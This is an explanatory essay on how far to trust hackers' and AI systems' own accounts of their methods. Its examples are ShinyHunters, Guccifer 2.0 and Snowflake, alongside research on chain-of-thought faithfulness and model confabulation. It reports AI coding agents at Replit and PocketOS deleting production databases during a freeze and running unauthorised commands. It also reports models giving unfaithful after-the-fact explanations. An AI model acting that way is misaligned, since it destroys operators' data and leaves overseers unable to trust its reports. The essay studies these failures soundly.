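# How far to trust attackers' and AI systems' own accounts of what they did

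## Self-reports about method and how they can be wrong

A self-report about method is an attacker's or AI system's own account of how it did something or what led to it. Hackers give such accounts to journalists, to their victims and on their own websites. AI systems give them when a user asks why the system gave an answer or took a step. Break-in investigators and researchers who study AI models both have to decide how much of these accounts to believe.

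In September 2026 the data-extortion group ShinyHunters defaced the FBI's jobs website and announced that it held data on all the bureau's employees and applicants. The group claimed to have used a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix, in Oracle's PeopleSoft, which large organisations use to manage staff and invoices (Muncaster, 2026, *ShinyHunters Claims FBI Hack Via PeopleSoft Zero Day*). Other evidence pointed to an older flaw. The security firm Mandiant found the group exploiting a PeopleSoft bug that Oracle had patched on 10 June, at organisations that had put workarounds in place without installing the patch (Greig, 2026, *ShinyHunters exploiting workarounds for Oracle PeopleSoft bug, Mandiant warns*). In October the FBI's cyber chief blamed a contractor's failure to apply an available fix (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FBI removes Accenture contractor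 after missed security patch led to breach*).

The other example does not involve a criminal. In July 2025, a coding agent (an AI model that can run commands as well as write text) from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. When questioned, the agent admitted to running unauthorised commands and to "panicking in response to empty queries", in the words of Fortune (2025).

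ShinyHunters presumably knew which flaw it had used, and had reasons to describe its work flatteringly. The Replit agent's account could be wrong even if the agent had no wish to deceive. It is unclear whether anything in the program corresponded to the word "panicking", and whether the program could check.

### How, who and whether

People easily confuse how something happened with who did it and whether it happened at all. Security analysts use "attribution" to mean establishing who carried out an intrusion. Working out how the intruders got in is a separate job, and answering one question may leave the other open. Greig notes that Dutch police announced the arrest of a suspected ShinyHunters member on 28 September 2026. Even a conviction for the FBI break-in would not by itself establish which PeopleSoft flaw the group used.

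It can also be unclear whether a breach happened at all. In August 2026 the group posted what appeared to be screenshots of an internal dashboard at ReliaQuest, a threat intelligence firm. *ReliaQuest Rejects Compromise Claims After ShinyHunters Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the firm's account. A caller posing as one of its security staff directed an employee to a fake login page, where the employee entered a password and then approved the prompt on their phone. This gave the attacker a brief, view-only session on the dashboard. ReliaQuest said that the attacker reached no applications, systems or customer data, and it called claims of a compromise false. The firm itself described the method, and the remaining dispute was over whether the episode counted as a breach.

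### What a model writes, and when

Judging an AI system's account of what it did requires knowing what records the system leaves. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) compares the way this text sounds to what a tutor might say while helping a student. A tool call is a model's request to run a command, a search or another program, together with the result it gets back. The transcript records the reasoning, tool calls and results of one run in order.

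An agent repairing a faulty program might write that the date format is the likely cause and that it will run the tests. It then issues the request. The software around the model, rather than the model itself, runs the tests and returns the output, which the model reads before continuing. If the agent later reports that it ran the tests, anyone can look for the request in the transcript, but if it reports that it suspected the date format all along, the only evidence is other text it wrote.

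Reasoning that a language model writes before it acts can be a cause of the act, because the model produces text a small piece at a time and each piece depends on everything before it. To test how often this happens, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut or corrupted models' reasoning and restarted them from the altered text. Amii recounts that accuracy fell sharply on hard problems, but on easy ones it hardly changed even when the researchers deleted all the reasoning. Written reasoning therefore does not always affect the answer. Researchers use the term faithfulness for the degree to which a stated explanation names the factors that produced the output. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers planted hints in the prompt, models that used them admitted it in only a minority of cases.

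A model's answer to "why did you do that?" comes after the act, so it cannot have contributed to it. The model composes the answer from the transcript so far, the question, and what it learned in training about how people and programs explain themselves. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a clear case, in which a model examined the style of a text it had just written and inferred a report about itself from that. An outsider with the same text could have made the same inference. For that reason, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) does not count such inferences as introspection, and requires that the model register its own state internally before putting it into words. Few after-the-fact explanations come with any evidence that the model did this. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database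 and backups of the software company PocketOS with a single call, then wrote "I violated every principle I was given", which Live Science used as a headline. Anyone with the agent's instructions and a log of that call could have written the same sentence.

Human attackers also leave messages written before and after their attacks. In October 2026 an unidentified source published thousands of internal messages from a Russian extortion gang. In *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending 'agents' into US law firms*, Martin (2026) found apparent records of real extortion in them alongside abandoned plans, boasting and violent fantasy. The gang wrote much of this for its own members, so it had one less reason to exaggerate, but a message describing a plan doesn't show that the gang carried it out.

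### Four ways a report can fail

A self-report can be wrong because the speaker lies, has no access to the true cause, or interprets the evidence with a bias, or because someone has altered the record of what the speaker said or did.

Extortionists may lie about what they did. ShinyHunters gave the FBI an ultimatum, then told the news site Hackread that it had never planned to publish or sell the data and that the ultimatum was part of a marketing campaign, as Waqas (2026) reported in *ShinyHunters Says FBI Data Won't Be Leaked When Ultimatum Ends*. Either the threat was a bluff or the later disclaimer was untrue. The group also had a motive to lie about its method. Its quarrel with the FBI began with a public notice of 15 May stating, among other things, that the group exaggerates its access to sensitive information, and claiming an exploit nobody else knew of would help counter that charge.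 The motive doesn't prove that it lied, since a group that had found its way past the published workarounds might honestly think its technique was new. The FBI's account is also convenient for the FBI, since it blames a contractor. Mandiant's finding deserves more weight than either account because it supplies corroboration, meaning support from evidence that does not depend on the speaker. The firm based its finding on analysis of compromised systems, though the finding concerns the campaign as a whole and not the FBI's server in particular.

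An honest speaker can give a wrong account of their method because they don't know what it was. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the classic evidence, which is about people. In an experiment presented as a consumer survey, the researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop, asked 52 passers-by which was of the best quality, and then asked why. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it. The researchers found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the stockings' smell.

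Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this position, without noticing it, work out what would plausibly cause such a choice and report that, rather than remembering how they chose. Their reports are right when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible, and wrong otherwise. Another of their experiments supports this idea. Students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them in a version without its description of a baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact. Of those who had read the description, 86 per cent said that it had increased the impact. Students who had read the shortened version predicted almost exactly the same effect, so the readers' reports about their own experience were no more accurate than other people's guesses.

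Critics have argued that these results don't justify a general distrust of introspection. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that the evidence compares individuals' reports with effects measured across groups, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recalls. This is a reasonable objection to the stocking study. Even with no position effect, about 13 of the 52 shoppers would have picked the right-most pair, so nobody can say that position decided any particular shopper's choice. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the deciding itself, and that only the deciding is a proper target of introspection. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that people can reliably answer an investigator who asks "What led you to do it?", because that question is about causes.

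Psychologists call it confabulation when a speaker with no access to the truth gives a false account without intending to deceive. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that some apparent introspection in today's models is confabulation. The *Rabbit, Run* comparison also suggests testing for it by checking whether the speaker does better than a well-informed outsider. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. Song and colleagues, however, found that models' stated judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Agentic Large Language Models*, which reports both results, concludes that any privileged access models have to their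 own workings is narrow and unreliable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) is even more sceptical, arguing that a model could pass Binder's test by working out internally what it would answer and reporting the result, with no insight into why. In the paper's own experiments, a simple statistical classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model reporting on itself.

Biased reading differs from missing access because the speaker has the relevant evidence but gives it the wrong weight. For example, the repair agent might have forty passed tests and one warning in its transcript, and still report the program fixed. The ReliaQuest episode may be a human example. Both parties knew of the same short session on the same dashboard, but each interpreted it in its own favour. ShinyHunters taunted the firm with it ("Who's hunting who?"), while the firm described it as a defence that had held. Biased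 reading is easier to remedy than missing access because a third party can look at the same evidence. The security company SOCRadar did so, and judged that the group's posts did not demonstrate access to ReliaQuest's networks.

Finally, the record itself may be incomplete or altered. Intruders leave artefacts (traces such as files, log entries, network addresses or pieces of code), but they can also remove them. ShinyHunters claims to wipe evidence from the machines it enters, so Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, quoted by Muncaster, advised PeopleSoft users to send their logs to another machine. A copy kept elsewhere can serve as telemetry, meaning records made automatically by a system that the actor does not control. Altered records cause a further problem for AI models, because the model itself relies on the transcript. Amii points out that when researchers restart a model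 from edited reasoning, it cannot tell the edited words from its own. If then asked to explain itself, the model may sincerely account for a thought it never produced.

Records also change by accident as people repeat them. Muncaster reports that an FBI spokesperson told 404 Media about the zero-day, while Greig reports that ShinyHunters made the PeopleSoft claim on its website and in interviews. The difference is large because Muncaster's version has the victim confirming the attacker's method, while Greig's has only the attacker's word. Muncaster's version appears to be a mistake, since the article's headline attributes the claim to the group and the FBI later blamed a missed patch.

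### How far a report should move an investigator

Probability theory has a rule for weighing a statement like this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose someone empties a hospital's server, and investigators think there is a one in five chance that a certain gang did it with a stolen password, which makes the prior odds 1 to 4. The gang then boasts that it did this. If the boast were true, the gang would post it with probability 0.6. Because the gang depends on its reputation, it would also post it with probability 0.6 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.6, which is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4 and the boast, though it may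 well be true, is not evidence that the gang did it.

Suppose the gang also names the employee whose password it used and gives the minute of the login. Both details match the hospital's logs, and nobody has published either. A guilty gang might offer such details half the time, while an innocent one might do so perhaps once in a hundred. That ratio of 50 raises the odds of guilt to 50 to 4, and the probability from 20 per cent to about 93. In practice nobody knows these numbers exactly, and analysts often use grades for the reliability of a source instead. The rule still helps them focus on how often the speaker would have said the same thing if it were false.

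Different parts of one statement can deserve different verdicts. The Replit agent's admission that it ran unauthorised commands can be checked against the tool calls. But a model trained on human writing might well say it panicked after any disaster, whatever led up to it, so that remark probably has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence of the cause.

Investigators still collect self-reports because the actor may be the only witness to its motive and to any steps that left no trace. Between May and June 2026, ShinyHunters used a PeopleSoft zero-day against more than a hundred organisations, most of them universities. Povolny told Muncaster that the group later said it had first targeted an FBI PeopleSoft server and failed to get in. Investigators could learn from the universities' logs how the intruders entered, but not that the universities were a second choice. Povolny took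 the story seriously enough to call the education sector "collateral damage from a failed shot at the bureau", but that explanation has no basis if the group made the story up.

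## Guccifer 2.0 and the break-in at the Democratic National Committee, 2016

On 14 June 2016 the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party, announced that Russian government hackers had broken into its network. The next day somebody using the name Guccifer 2.0 opened a blog, posted stolen party documents and claimed to have broken in alone. ShinyHunters was presumably describing its own work, even if it exaggerated about the FBI, but the writers behind Guccifer 2.0 were in all likelihood describing somebody else's. They also described a method of entry that nobody had used.

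### The persona's story

In the first post, which Snopes (2016) quoted at length, Guccifer 2.0 mocked CrowdStrike, the security firm that had investigated the break-in for the DNC and blamed two groups of Russian spies. "I'm very pleased the company appreciated my skills so highly", the post said, and it called the job "easy, very easy". In an email to The Smoking Gun, a website that publishes documents about crime, Guccifer 2.0 also claimed to have taken "thousands of files and mails" and passed them to WikiLeaks.

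The persona described its method on 21 June in a Twitter chat with Motherboard, Vice's technology site. It claimed to be Romanian, like the original Guccifer, a hacker named Marcel Lazar. It said it had got in during the summer of 2015 through an unknown flaw in NGP VAN, software that Democratic campaigns use to organise their work with voters. It claimed to have then installed Trojans (malicious programs that pass for harmless ones) on several PCs and evaded CrowdStrike for a long time by switching machines weekly. It said it lost access on 12 June, when the DNC "rebooted their system".

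Parts of Guccifer 2.0's account fitted the facts. The persona plainly held stolen Democratic documents. CrowdStrike had traced one of the two intrusions back to the summer of 2015, and it cleared the network between 10 and 13 June. But CrowdStrike had published the 2015 date a week before the interview, and Law&Crime noted that the persona's timeline somewhat matched this public report. A real lone hacker would have given that date, and so would an impostor who had read the news, so the match does little to show which one the persona was. Having the documents is better evidence, but only that the persona had some connection to whoever took them.

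Guccifer 2.0's boast about dodging CrowdStrike fits less well with the firm's own chronology, which dates its first involvement to 30 April 2016 (CrowdStrike, 2020). The persona could have been hiding from the firm for only about six weeks of the year or so it claimed to have spent inside the network.

### Could anyone have got in through NGP VAN?

ThreatConnect, a company that analyses hacking groups, checked whether the claimed route was feasible. NGP VAN runs its voter database, VoteBuilder, on its own servers, and campaign staff log in over the web. The persona had said in a question-and-answer blog post on 30 June that a good specialist could find a zero-day by "fuzzing" and by using IDA Pro and WinDbg. Fuzzing means feeding a program malformed input until it misbehaves. IDA Pro translates a program file back into readable instructions, and WinDbg lets an analyst watch the program as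 it runs or crashes. Both tools need a copy of the program, and ThreatConnect's *Guccifer 2.0* explains that VoteBuilder's customers don't have one. An attacker could fuzz the live service from outside, but would need different tools and would probably fill NGP VAN's logs with errors.

The persona also claimed to have used the same bug that had let Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign see data belonging to Hillary Clinton's. NGP VAN introduced that bug in an update on 16 December 2015, months after the supposed break-in. The bug let logged-in users search and view some of another campaign's voter scores. It gave them no control over NGP VAN's servers, let alone PCs in the DNC's offices, so nobody could have used it to plant Trojans on those PCs.

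The persona may have meant a different flaw. "Unknown" is an odd way to describe a bug that had made national news, and another flaw might well have existed in the summer of 2015. That would resolve the objection about dates, but an intruder who broke into an online service would still have to get from the service's machines into the DNC's network.

ThreatConnect's other arguments are weaker. Its earlier *Shiny Object?* argues that an attacker would be unlikely to use an expensive zero-day on niche political software when stealing a password would do. That is sensible, but attackers are sometimes wasteful. ThreatConnect also noted that nobody reported an outside intruder after the scrutiny that followed the Sanders incident, but that is evidence only if the people checking would have noticed one. It added that the persona's boast of an easy break-in would have been more convincing if the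 persona had claimed to use spear-phishing (deceptive emails written for particular people).

### What investigators found instead

Investigators needed traces from the machines to establish what happened, because showing that a story is implausible isn't enough. CrowdStrike copied the DNC's disks and memory and found two sets of tools. The group it calls Cozy Bear had installed two backdoors, one named SeaDaddy and the other a single line of PowerShell, a Windows scripting language. The group it calls Fancy Bear had used X-Agent, which could record keystrokes, transfer files and run commands, and X-Tunnel, which could carry traffic out of the network. CrowdStrike reported no third intruder. It described the phishing that both groups commonly use, but did not report in June 2016 how either had got into the DNC.

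In July 2018 a grand jury in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia indicted twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018) alleges that their route into the DNC began at another organisation, the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), the party's campaign arm for the House of Representatives. On about 6 April 2016 a DCCC employee received a spear-phishing email, clicked on the link and entered her password. Six days later the officers used that password to enter the DCCC's network, and they later installed X-Agent on at least ten of its computers.

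X-Agent logged what DCCC staff typed and took screenshots. Around 18 April, the officers used it to capture the login of a DCCC employee who also had access to the DNC's network, and they used that login to enter the network. By June they had reached about 33 DNC computers. They compressed gigabytes of documents and used X-Tunnel to move them to a computer the GRU had leased in Illinois. From about 25 May to 1 June, they also took thousands of emails from the DNC's mail server. No step in this account relied on a flaw in NGP VAN.

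The U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses* notes that the defendants are presumed innocent, but the prosecutors' account deserves far more weight than Guccifer 2.0's. It gives dates, machines and named programs that investigators can check, and it agrees with CrowdStrike's earlier findings on X-Agent, X-Tunnel and Fancy Bear's arrival in April. The agreement is only partly independent, since CrowdStrike had given its evidence to the FBI. But prosecutors also described how the officers used a control panel on a leased server in Arizona, a detail CrowdStrike could not have learned from the DNC's disks alone. The charges do not explain how Cozy Bear broke into the network the year before.

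The intruders had tried to prevent such a reconstruction. According to the indictment, they cleared the event logs on a DNC computer in May and deleted the control panel's login history in June. CrowdStrike had already found Fancy Bear wiping logs and resetting file timestamps.

### Evidence about the author

Much of the early evidence against Guccifer 2.0 concerned the writer's identity. When Motherboard asked for an explanation of the hack in Romanian, the persona stalled, and native speakers found its few short sentences full of mistakes. It also dropped "the" and "a" in English. Romanian has articles and Russian doesn't, and a specialist in Slavic syntax told Motherboard that she wouldn't necessarily expect a Romanian to make this mistake. M.J. Connolly, a linguist at Boston College, saw "no smoking gun", said many of the traits were not Russian, and thought the writer could be Moldovan.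 The linguistic evidence has no bearing on the NGP VAN claim, since either a Russian or a Romanian could exploit a software flaw.

Guccifer 2.0 gave two Motherboard reporters the same answer, word for word, when they asked how it had hacked the DNC, which suggests that the answer was prepared. Its English was much better in the 30 June post, but Motherboard quoted a security researcher known as Pwn All The Things, who noticed that the quality dropped quickly when the subject became technical. ThreatConnect concluded that the writers and the hackers were different people.

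The 2018 charges fit that conclusion. Prosecutors attributed the break-ins mainly to one GRU unit, 26165, and the releases under the Guccifer 2.0 name partly to another, 74455. If they are right, the NGP VAN story may combine two of the ways a self-report can fail, because the people lying about the method may also not have known the true one in much detail.

Document metadata, the information that software stores in a file about its history, showed how somebody had handled the documents after the theft. Almost all the files in the first two releases had creation dates later than the news of the breach, and the ones labelled as Word documents were really in an older format, RTF. Some contained error messages in Russian. The persona told Motherboard that the Russian metadata was its "watermark". ThreatConnect inferred that somebody had processed or altered the files before posting them. These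 details are good evidence of that but weak evidence of where that person came from, and they don't show how the files left the DNC.

Prosecutors had stronger evidence of authorship. On 15 June 2016, between 4.19 and 4.56 p.m. Moscow time, somebody logged in to a Moscow server managed by Unit 74455 and searched for phrases including "some hundred sheets", "think twice about" and "company's competence". All three appeared in the persona's first post, which the indictment times at 7.02 p.m. ThreatConnect had the blog going public at 13:44 UTC (4.44 p.m. in Moscow), during the searches, though that may be when the blog was created. On either timing, somebody using a GRU server was checking the post's odd English within three hours of its publication.

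Payments connected the persona to the break-in. The officers allegedly used bitcoin to buy an account with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides where a user is connecting from, and later used it to log in to Guccifer 2.0's Twitter account. They had opened the VPN account from a server that they also used to register malicious domains for the DCCC and DNC hacks. Bitcoin payments are recorded in a public ledger, so the officers could not delete them as they had deleted logs.

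This evidence bears only indirectly on how the attackers got in. If GRU officers wrote the posts, they had an obvious reason to describe a break-in by a lone Romanian. That makes everything the persona said about the break-in less credible, but it doesn't reveal how the GRU got in. Likewise, proof that nobody used NGP VAN would show that the persona was wrong, but not that the GRU wrote the posts, because a lone Romanian who had used a stolen password might also invent a more impressive technique.

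### How intelligence analysts state such judgements

In June 2016 ThreatConnect weighed whether Guccifer 2.0 was an independent hacker or a Russian deception. It favoured the second explanation, on evidence it called strong but circumstantial. It also recorded an argument against this conclusion, which was that Russian spies would have had the original documents and would have confused people more by posting them unaltered.

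US intelligence agencies have a more formal system for expressing such judgements. Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to choose from fixed terms for how likely something is:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
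| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and depends on how good the basis for the judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst might therefore write that intruders almost certainly entered the DNC with stolen credentials, then add in a second sentence that confidence in this is high because the evidence comes from several kinds of record. The directive also tells analysts to describe what affects a source's credibility, including access, motivation and "possible denial and deception". All three factors count heavily against Guccifer 2.0 as a source on how the break-in was done.

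According to a National Intelligence University paper written in 2019 and released in 2024, the directive never defined its confidence levels, so agencies applied different criteria. The scales for likelihood and confidence are also not fully independent. In the paper's example, it makes no sense for an analyst to write that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgment.

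In January 2017 U.S. intelligence agencies published an unclassified assessment of Russian activity in the election. Pindrop, a security company, quoted its judgement on the persona: "We assess with high confidence that the GRU used the Guccifer 2.0 persona". The agencies added that Guccifer 2.0 had made "multiple contradictory statements" while claiming to be an independent Romanian. Their judgement concerned who released the files, and an account of how the intruders got in came later, in the indictment. Pindrop noted that the assessment avoided technical evidence. In the accompanying *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2017), the agencies explained that they can rarely publish the precise basis of a judgement without exposing their sources. The persona dismissed the technical evidence as "a crude fake", The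 Washington Times (2017) reported.

The assessment's use of "high confidence" became controversial again in 2025, when the CIA reviewed how analysts had produced the assessment. DiResta (2025) explains in *Retconning 'Russiagate'* that the reviewers questioned that confidence level for one judgement, that President Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. They found the overall assessment "defensible" (The Japan Times, 2025). The dispute was about Putin's aims and does not change the evidence on how the intruders got in.

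### The claim that an insider copied the files

A different challenge did concern method. In July 2017 Veteran Intelligence Professionals for Sanity, a group of former US intelligence officers, argued in a public memorandum that somebody with physical access to the DNC's computers had copied the data, and that no hacker had taken it over the internet. The group relied on an anonymous analyst's study of an archive that Guccifer 2.0 had released in September 2016. From the files' timestamps, the analyst calculated that somebody had copied 1,976 megabytes in 87 seconds on the evening of 5 July 2016, US Eastern time:

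1,976 megabytes ÷ 87 seconds ≈ 22.7 megabytes per second

The former officers thought this speed was too fast for someone stealing the files over the internet and about right for someone copying them onto a USB stick. The Eastern time zone seemed to place the copying on the American east coast.

The calculation is sound, but it may have nothing to do with the theft. Copying a file can give it a new timestamp, so the times may record a later copy made by somebody who already had the files. Anyone preparing the archive for release could have moved it between two disks, or between two folders on a rented server, at that speed. The date supports this reading, because 5 July was three weeks after CrowdStrike had finished clearing the network. The time zone is a setting on a computer and needn't match the computer's location. Even if it did match, a fast copy made inside the United States would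 not be surprising, because the indictment alleges that the GRU leased machines in Arizona and Illinois. Several members of the veterans' group publicly dissented from the memorandum.

These replies show that either an insider with a USB stick or a remote thief tidying up stolen files could have left the timestamps. The timestamps therefore hardly help to decide between the two, so the case for a remote theft has to rest on other evidence.

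Some of that evidence was less direct than its supporters implied. In testimony declassified in 2020, Shawn Henry of CrowdStrike said that the firm had no concrete evidence of data leaving the DNC, because it had no sensor on the network at the time. CrowdStrike inferred the theft from circumstantial evidence, and says that investigators who arrive after a break-in seldom see data leave. The indictment later supplied much of the missing detail by alleging transfers to Illinois through X-Tunnel. Those allegations are far more specific than anything the insider theory offers, but public scrutiny has tested them less severely than a trial would.

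Even if the insider theory is right, Guccifer 2.0 still lied about the method, because the persona claimed to have broken in from outside through NGP VAN.

### Planted evidence

The former officers also argued that somebody had doctored the released files to incriminate Russia. This is reasonable as a general worry, since anyone can set a computer to Russian before saving a document, and Motherboard had raised the possibility that the persona was making its language mistakes on purpose.

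Forgers planted evidence of this kind in Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted computer systems at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in February 2018. Its data-wiping component contained a misleading "Rich header", a small block of data that Microsoft's development tools put into many Windows programs to list the tools and versions used to build them. The header exactly matched one in earlier malware from Lazarus, a hacking group that many investigators link to North Korea, so the two pieces of malware appeared to come from the same developers.

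Researchers at the security company Kaspersky compared the program's Rich header with the rest of its code. The header indicated that the program had been built with Visual C++ 6, a compiler from 1998. But the code referred to mscoree.dll, a Windows component that did not exist in 1998, and other features pointed to Visual Studio 2010. The researchers concluded that somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus file to mislead investigators. Windows ignores the Rich header when it runs a program, so the forger could replace it without breaking anything. Making the rest of the program match would have meant rebuilding it with old tools. Anyone who edits a record, including an AI model's transcript, has the same problem of making the change consistent with the rest of the record.

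The evidence in the DNC case varies in how hard it would have been to fake. Russian error messages in a document would have been very easy to plant. Staging the whole chain that prosecutors described would have taken much more work, because it included malware on dozens of computers reporting to a server in Arizona, domains registered months in advance, and payments in a public ledger that connect them. The chain is therefore better evidence that the intruders used stolen passwords and X-Agent.

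Kaspersky's finding removed the main link to North Korea but did not establish who had written Olympic Destroyer. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six GRU officers over the Olympic Destroyer attack and others. All six belonged to Unit 74455, and someone had used that unit's server to look up English phrases that Guccifer 2.0 used.

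## The Snowflake data thefts, 2024: what the extortionists and the company said

Guccifer 2.0 invented a break-in story to hide a state's role. Criminal extortionists have a different reason to misdescribe their methods, because some methods frighten victims more than others.

Snowflake is an American company that stores and analyses other organisations' data in the cloud. Each customer has its own account, or "instance", which its staff log in to over the web. In late May 2024 the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to hold personal data on 560 million customers of Ticketmaster and 30 million of Santander, a bank. Both companies used Snowflake. People soon disagreed about whether the thieves had broken into Snowflake itself or into individual customers' accounts.

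### One stolen login or many

On 31 May Hudson Rock, a firm that sells intelligence about infostealers (malicious programs that copy saved passwords from a computer), published its conversations with somebody who claimed to be behind the thefts. The Record's *Cloud company Snowflake denies that reported breach originated with its products* summarises the story. The person claiming responsibility said they had used stolen credentials to sign in to a Snowflake employee's account on ServiceNow, a separate platform for managing IT work, and had generated session tokens there. A website issues these codes after a login so that the user doesn't have to keep entering a password, and anybody who holds a valid one can pass for that user. The person said the credentials came from an infostealer that had infected the employee's machine in October 2023, and suggested that 400 companies were affected.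 Hudson Rock concluded that "a single credential resulted in the exfiltration of potentially hundreds of companies".

The speaker supplied a file that appeared to list more than 2,000 customer instances on Snowflake's European servers, along with signs of the infection. Both could be genuine even if the story was false. A list of instances doesn't give access to the data in them, and a password stolen from an employee's infected computer might never be used. Neither item is evidence for the most important step in the story, using a ServiceNow login to obtain tokens for a different system.

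Snowflake gave a rival account, first alone and then on 2 June in a joint statement with CrowdStrike and Mandiant. According to Snowflake (2024), the thieves had bought customers' passwords or collected them with infostealers, then used them to log in to accounts without multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The three firms said they had found no evidence that a flaw in Snowflake's platform, a breach of it, or credentials stolen from its staff had caused the thefts.

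Hudson Rock took its post down and on 3 June attributed the decision to a letter from Snowflake's lawyers, without citing a mistake in the post. A company might send such a letter about a damaging report whether or not the report was true, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about how the thieves got in.

### Mandiant's figures

In April, Mandiant obtained intelligence about stolen database records and traced them to one organisation's Snowflake instance (SiliconANGLE, 2024). It alerted Snowflake to a wider campaign on 22 May. Because Mandiant came to the case through a victim, its findings are more independent than those of a firm that Snowflake had called in to answer the accusations, although Mandiant later worked with Snowflake.

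Mandiant published its evidence on 10 June, and TechTarget's *Mandiant* (2024) quotes it. Mandiant and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations that thieves might have accessed their data. For the victims that hired Mandiant directly, the firm traced the break-in to exposed credentials. At least 79.7 per cent of the accounts the thieves used had credentials that were already exposed, and some customers had not changed those passwords in four years. The Stack adds that the earliest exposure dated from November 2020 and that Mandiant identified six kinds of infostealer. Some had infected computers that contractors also used to play games and download pirated software.

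The figure of 79.7 per cent means little without knowing how common exposed passwords were among Snowflake accounts in general. If the thieves could make tokens for any customer they liked, the accounts they used should have resembled the rest. Mandiant said it had identified "hundreds" of exposed Snowflake customer credentials since 2020, and Snowflake had 9,822 customers at the end of April 2024. Suppose that "hundreds" meant 999, and that each customer had only one login:

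999 ÷ 9,822 ≈ 10 per cent

The real share of known exposures was probably much lower, since a large company gives logins to many of its staff. Exposed passwords were therefore at least seven times as common among the accounts the thieves used as among Snowflake accounts generally. Investigators presumably searched harder for leaks affecting known victims, which would exaggerate the difference, but the search would have to be very uneven to explain all of it. About a fifth of the accounts the thieves used had no known leak. That isn't surprising, because criminals trade many stolen passwords privately, but the thieves could also have got into some of those accounts another way.

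Mandiant's statement that the affected instances "did not require multi-factor authentication" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any Snowflake customer would have fitted that description in June 2024. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Snowflake did not give administrators a setting to require MFA until July, and that users previously had to enrol themselves. The joint statement's observation that the campaign was aimed at individual users who logged in with only a password is more useful, because a thief with forged tokens would have had no obvious reason to avoid users who needed more than a password.

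### The former employee's demo account

Snowflake did concede part of the intruder's story. It said somebody had obtained a former employee's personal credentials and used them to enter demo accounts, which staff use to show the product to customers. Neither MFA nor Okta, the sign-in service for Snowflake's corporate systems, protected these accounts. Snowflake said they held no sensitive data and had no connection to its corporate or production systems.

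CrowdStrike said in its final summary, which Snowflake released in July, that an infostealer had captured the credentials and that the attacker had used the demo accounts from 17 April to 24 May. CrowdStrike found no infostealer on the former employee's company laptop, so it inferred that the theft had happened on another machine. It also found that the attacker could not reach any customer's account from the demo accounts.

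The dates support CrowdStrike on that last point. Mandiant saw the thieves targeting customers' instances by 14 April, three days before the first recorded use of the demo accounts, and US prosecutors later dated the start of the thefts to February. The demo accounts cannot explain the first thefts unless CrowdStrike missed earlier access to them.

This argument doesn't rule out the ServiceNow story, because the speaker dated the infection to October 2023. CrowdStrike's finding that nobody compromised Snowflake's corporate systems counts against the story, as does the fact that stolen customer passwords can explain the thefts without it. The speaker quite possibly took a small, real intrusion involving a Snowflake worker's password and used it to explain all the thefts. Stolen staff passwords were not hard to find. The Stack reports that Hudson Rock and another firm, SOS Intelligence, had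 each found a different Snowflake employee's credentials in leaked data, with no allegation that anybody had used them to steal customers' records.

### What each side gained

The extortionists had a lot to gain from saying they had breached Snowflake itself, whether or not it was true. According to CPO Magazine, ShinyHunters claimed to have demanded $20 million from the company. AT&T, one of the largest victims, reportedly paid $370,000 to have its stolen records deleted. A provider that has lost control of its platform could lose all its customers, so it has more reason to pay than a single customer protecting its own data.

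Snowflake benefited from the opposite account, that the thieves had used customers' passwords, because it made the thefts look like the customers' responsibility. The customers had reason to prefer the explanation that Snowflake itself had been breached. In July 2024 Senator Blumenthal's office (2024) complained that Snowflake, AT&T, Ticketmaster and others had "avoided taking direct responsibility" for breaches that appeared easy to prevent.

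Even if Snowflake's account of the method is right, it does not settle who was to blame. The customers left old passwords in use, but Snowflake had given their administrators no setting to make MFA compulsory. That design was a weakness even if it worked as intended, because a thief could get in with one old password. Snowflake later decided to enforce MFA by default for people using new accounts, and in December 2024 it announced that it would block password-only sign-ins by November 2025.

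### What the prosecutions added

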